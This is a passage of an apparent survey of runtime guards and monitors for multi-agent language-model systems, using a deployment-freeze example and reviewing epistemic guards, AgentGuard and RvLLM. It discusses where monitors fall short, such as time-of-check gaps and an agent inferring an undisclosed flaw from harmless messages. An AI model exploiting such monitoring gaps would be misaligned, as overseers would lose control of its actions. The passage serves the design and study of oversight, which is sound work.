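The experiments by He and colleagues support this division of labour. Showing the Interpreter the current state of the map raised GPT-4o's rate of exact matches at the four decisive turns from 10 to 50 percent. But the puzzles do not test classification and contain only public announcements, so a designer still has to measure how often the chosen model misreads their system's messages, especially corrections and withdrawals.

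### Designs without experiments

In *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2026) design a guard that tests what a particular agent knows before it acts, which Grounded Continuation does not do. A language model proposes an action in a fixed format. The guard permits the action if it is possible in the current symbolic state and its precondition, which may contain knowledge operators, is true there. Otherwise the guard denies the action and returns a label for the failed condition. The language model's confidence does not affect the decision.

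So far, the formal rules cover only calls in which two agents exchange all the secrets they have. In one example, agent a may call agent b only if a does not yet know b's secret, so the guard permits the first call and denies a second. The design also includes messages and announcements, but Nasiri and colleagues have not yet defined how these change the state, so the design cannot yet handle a one-way notice from the Planner.

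The model's probabilities describe how likely an agent considers each possible history of calls. An agent knows φ if φ has probability 1. Every history compatible with what the agent has seen has a positive probability, so the agent knows φ exactly when φ is true in all of them. Therefore, as Nasiri and colleagues prove, changing the probabilities never changes the guard's decision as long as they all stay positive. If this guard covered deployments, an Executor that was 99.9 percent sure there was no freeze would still fail the precondition K_E ¬p.

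Such a precondition is difficult to test because agents do not notice calls between others and cannot count them. Infinitely many histories can therefore look the same to an agent, so the guard cannot check them one by one. Nasiri and colleagues use a theorem by Apt and Wojtczak to prove that an algorithm can always decide the precondition if no knowledge operator appears inside another. The theorem applies to systems with at least three agents and no restrictions on who may call whom, and it gives no upper bound on the running time.

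This fragment is useful because it can express some of what one agent knows about another's information. Having a secret counts as a plain fact, so it needs no knowledge operator. If the freeze status is the Planner's secret, "the Planner knows that the Executor has learned the freeze status" needs only one operator. The theorem does not cover "the Executor knows that the Planner knows that the Executor has learned it", which needs two.

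The guard could also deny so many proposals that the agents never finish. Nasiri and colleagues bound the expected delay under strict conditions. Suppose the agents are at most five useful calls from their goal, the language model proposes a suitable call with probability at least 0.1 at every step, and no other action undoes progress. The agents then need at most 5/0.1 = 50 steps on average.

An implementation would have to test the precondition and record the action against the same version of the state. Otherwise the company could declare a freeze after the guard checks for one but before the Executor deploys. Nasiri and colleagues report no experiments and describe the implementation as future work.

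Epi-Logic is at an even earlier stage. It is meant to detect when an agent is working under assumptions that no longer apply, for example when an Executor wrongly treats today as a normal release day. The designer writes these assumptions as a "schema", with conditions that a program can test. A separate monitor combines seven measures of mismatch into a score and gradually reduces what the agent may do on its own. Outdated knowledge and violated conditions count separately, so good values elsewhere cannot offset them. Wetzk describes the paper's eight propositions as hypotheses without evidence.

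One of its conditions is that the monitor has at least one source of information that the monitored agent neither produces nor passes on. This is sensible for any monitor, so a monitor of the freeze rule should read the release calendar directly and not rely on the Executor's account of it.

### Measured recovery after a change

Alshammari and Bennis provide measurements for a system whose requirements combine knowledge and time, though its agents are simple learning programs and not language models. When conditions change and φ becomes true, the agents have to meet the following requirement:

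(¬E_G φ) U_≤α (□_<β E_G φ)

Here U means "until", α is the time limit for regaining knowledge, and β is the minimum period for keeping it. The formula requires that the agents not all know φ before that period begins, so a brief recovery violates it, even if the agents later regain the knowledge permanently before the deadline.

With time limits, a monitor can always reach a verdict. In the experiments, α is 550 and β is 600, so the monitor needs at most 1,150 steps. Under a similar requirement, the agents have 174 steps to return to optimal actions and 436 steps to sustain them. Alshammari and Bennis state that 1,150 steps are enough to check both requirements. But by their definition, actions start to recover only after knowledge has recovered, so the monitor may need 550 + 174 + 436 = 1,160 steps. Their simulation ends 1,100 steps after the change, so a run that used the full time limits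 would end without a verdict.

In the simulation, agents repeatedly choose among 16 options with random rewards, and the average rewards change suddenly at step 1,400. An agent that finds too many differences between predicted and actual rewards collects evidence about the new situation, then announces its conclusion. The table compares methods on a ring, where each agent communicates with two neighbours.

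| Method | Recovery, 10 agents | Messages | Recovery, 300 agents | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent learns alone | 1,100 steps | none | 1,100 steps | none |
| Agents constantly share statistics | 600 steps | 50,000 | 650 steps | 1,500,000 |
| Agents announce only changes in belief | 400 steps | 20 | 950 steps | 54,000 |
| The same, but agents act on their own evidence at once | 350 steps | 20 | 410 steps | 54,000 |
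| Agents share statistics and announce changes | 160 steps | 50,010 | 150 steps | 1,581,000 |

With ten agents, announcing only changes in belief led to faster recovery than constant sharing and needed 20 messages instead of 50,000. With 300 agents, this method was slower because an announcement has to travel around the ring. Letting agents act before the announcements had gone all the way around removed most of this delay.

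The comparison probably favours the agents that announce beliefs. They choose from a list of possible situations that includes the average reward of every option, while the simpler learners have to estimate the new averages from scratch. The recovery times also come from the rewards, not from a monitor that tested E_G φ. The 1,100 steps reported for agents that learn alone is exactly the time left in the simulation, so they may not have recovered before it ended.

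The Planner could use the same approach and send a message only when the freeze status changes. This depends on reliable delivery, which Alshammari and Bennis assume. If messages can get lost, an Executor that receives no message cannot conclude that the status is unchanged.

### Monitors without knowledge operators

Most runtime monitors for language-model agents track the agents' actions rather than their knowledge. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) presents a proof of concept that records an agent's actions and the resulting states. From the observed frequencies, it learns a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each outcome of an action. A model checker then repeatedly calculates quantities such as the probability that the agent will succeed or the expected number of steps until it finishes.

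Koohestani applies this to RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs. A low probability of success or a high expected number of steps can trigger an alert or stop the agent. The paper shows that the method is feasible but does not report how accurate its predictions are. In the freeze example, AgentGuard could estimate how often the Executor deploys without opening the calendar. It could not determine whether the Executor had found out the freeze status another way, because the learned model contains no record of what the Executor can rule out.

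Other systems test rules directly. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari et al., 2026) uses temporal logic to audit and monitor AI systems, predict violations and intervene. According to *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, Agent-C applies temporal rules while a model generates its tool calls, and VIGIL checks the order of an agent's interactions with its tools and how values pass between them.

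*RvLLM* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) checks a model's output against rules from experts, such as the ban on chewing gum on Singapore's trains. Another language model extracts the relevant statements from the text and marks each as true, false or unknown. RvLLM then uses ordinary logic to find contradictions. Adding this check raised the detection rate for violations of Singapore's railway law by 15.7 to 50.2 percent, depending on the model. In a test on solving inequalities, it found 52.2 percent of the wrong solutions. The extraction can go wrong, just as the classification of messages can.

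Such monitors are often sufficient for the freeze rule. Suppose the designer has shown that the calendar is always current and that nobody can declare a freeze after the Executor reads it and before the Executor deploys. The Executor then knows ¬p whenever it has just read that there is no freeze. The monitor only has to check that each deployment directly follows such a reading, which it can do without reasoning about possible worlds.

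This shortcut requires a known event that guarantees the knowledge. It does not work for □¬K_E s, the requirement that the Executor never learn of the undisclosed security flaw, because the Executor might infer the flaw from several individually harmless messages. To detect that, a monitor must compute which possibilities the messages together rule out.
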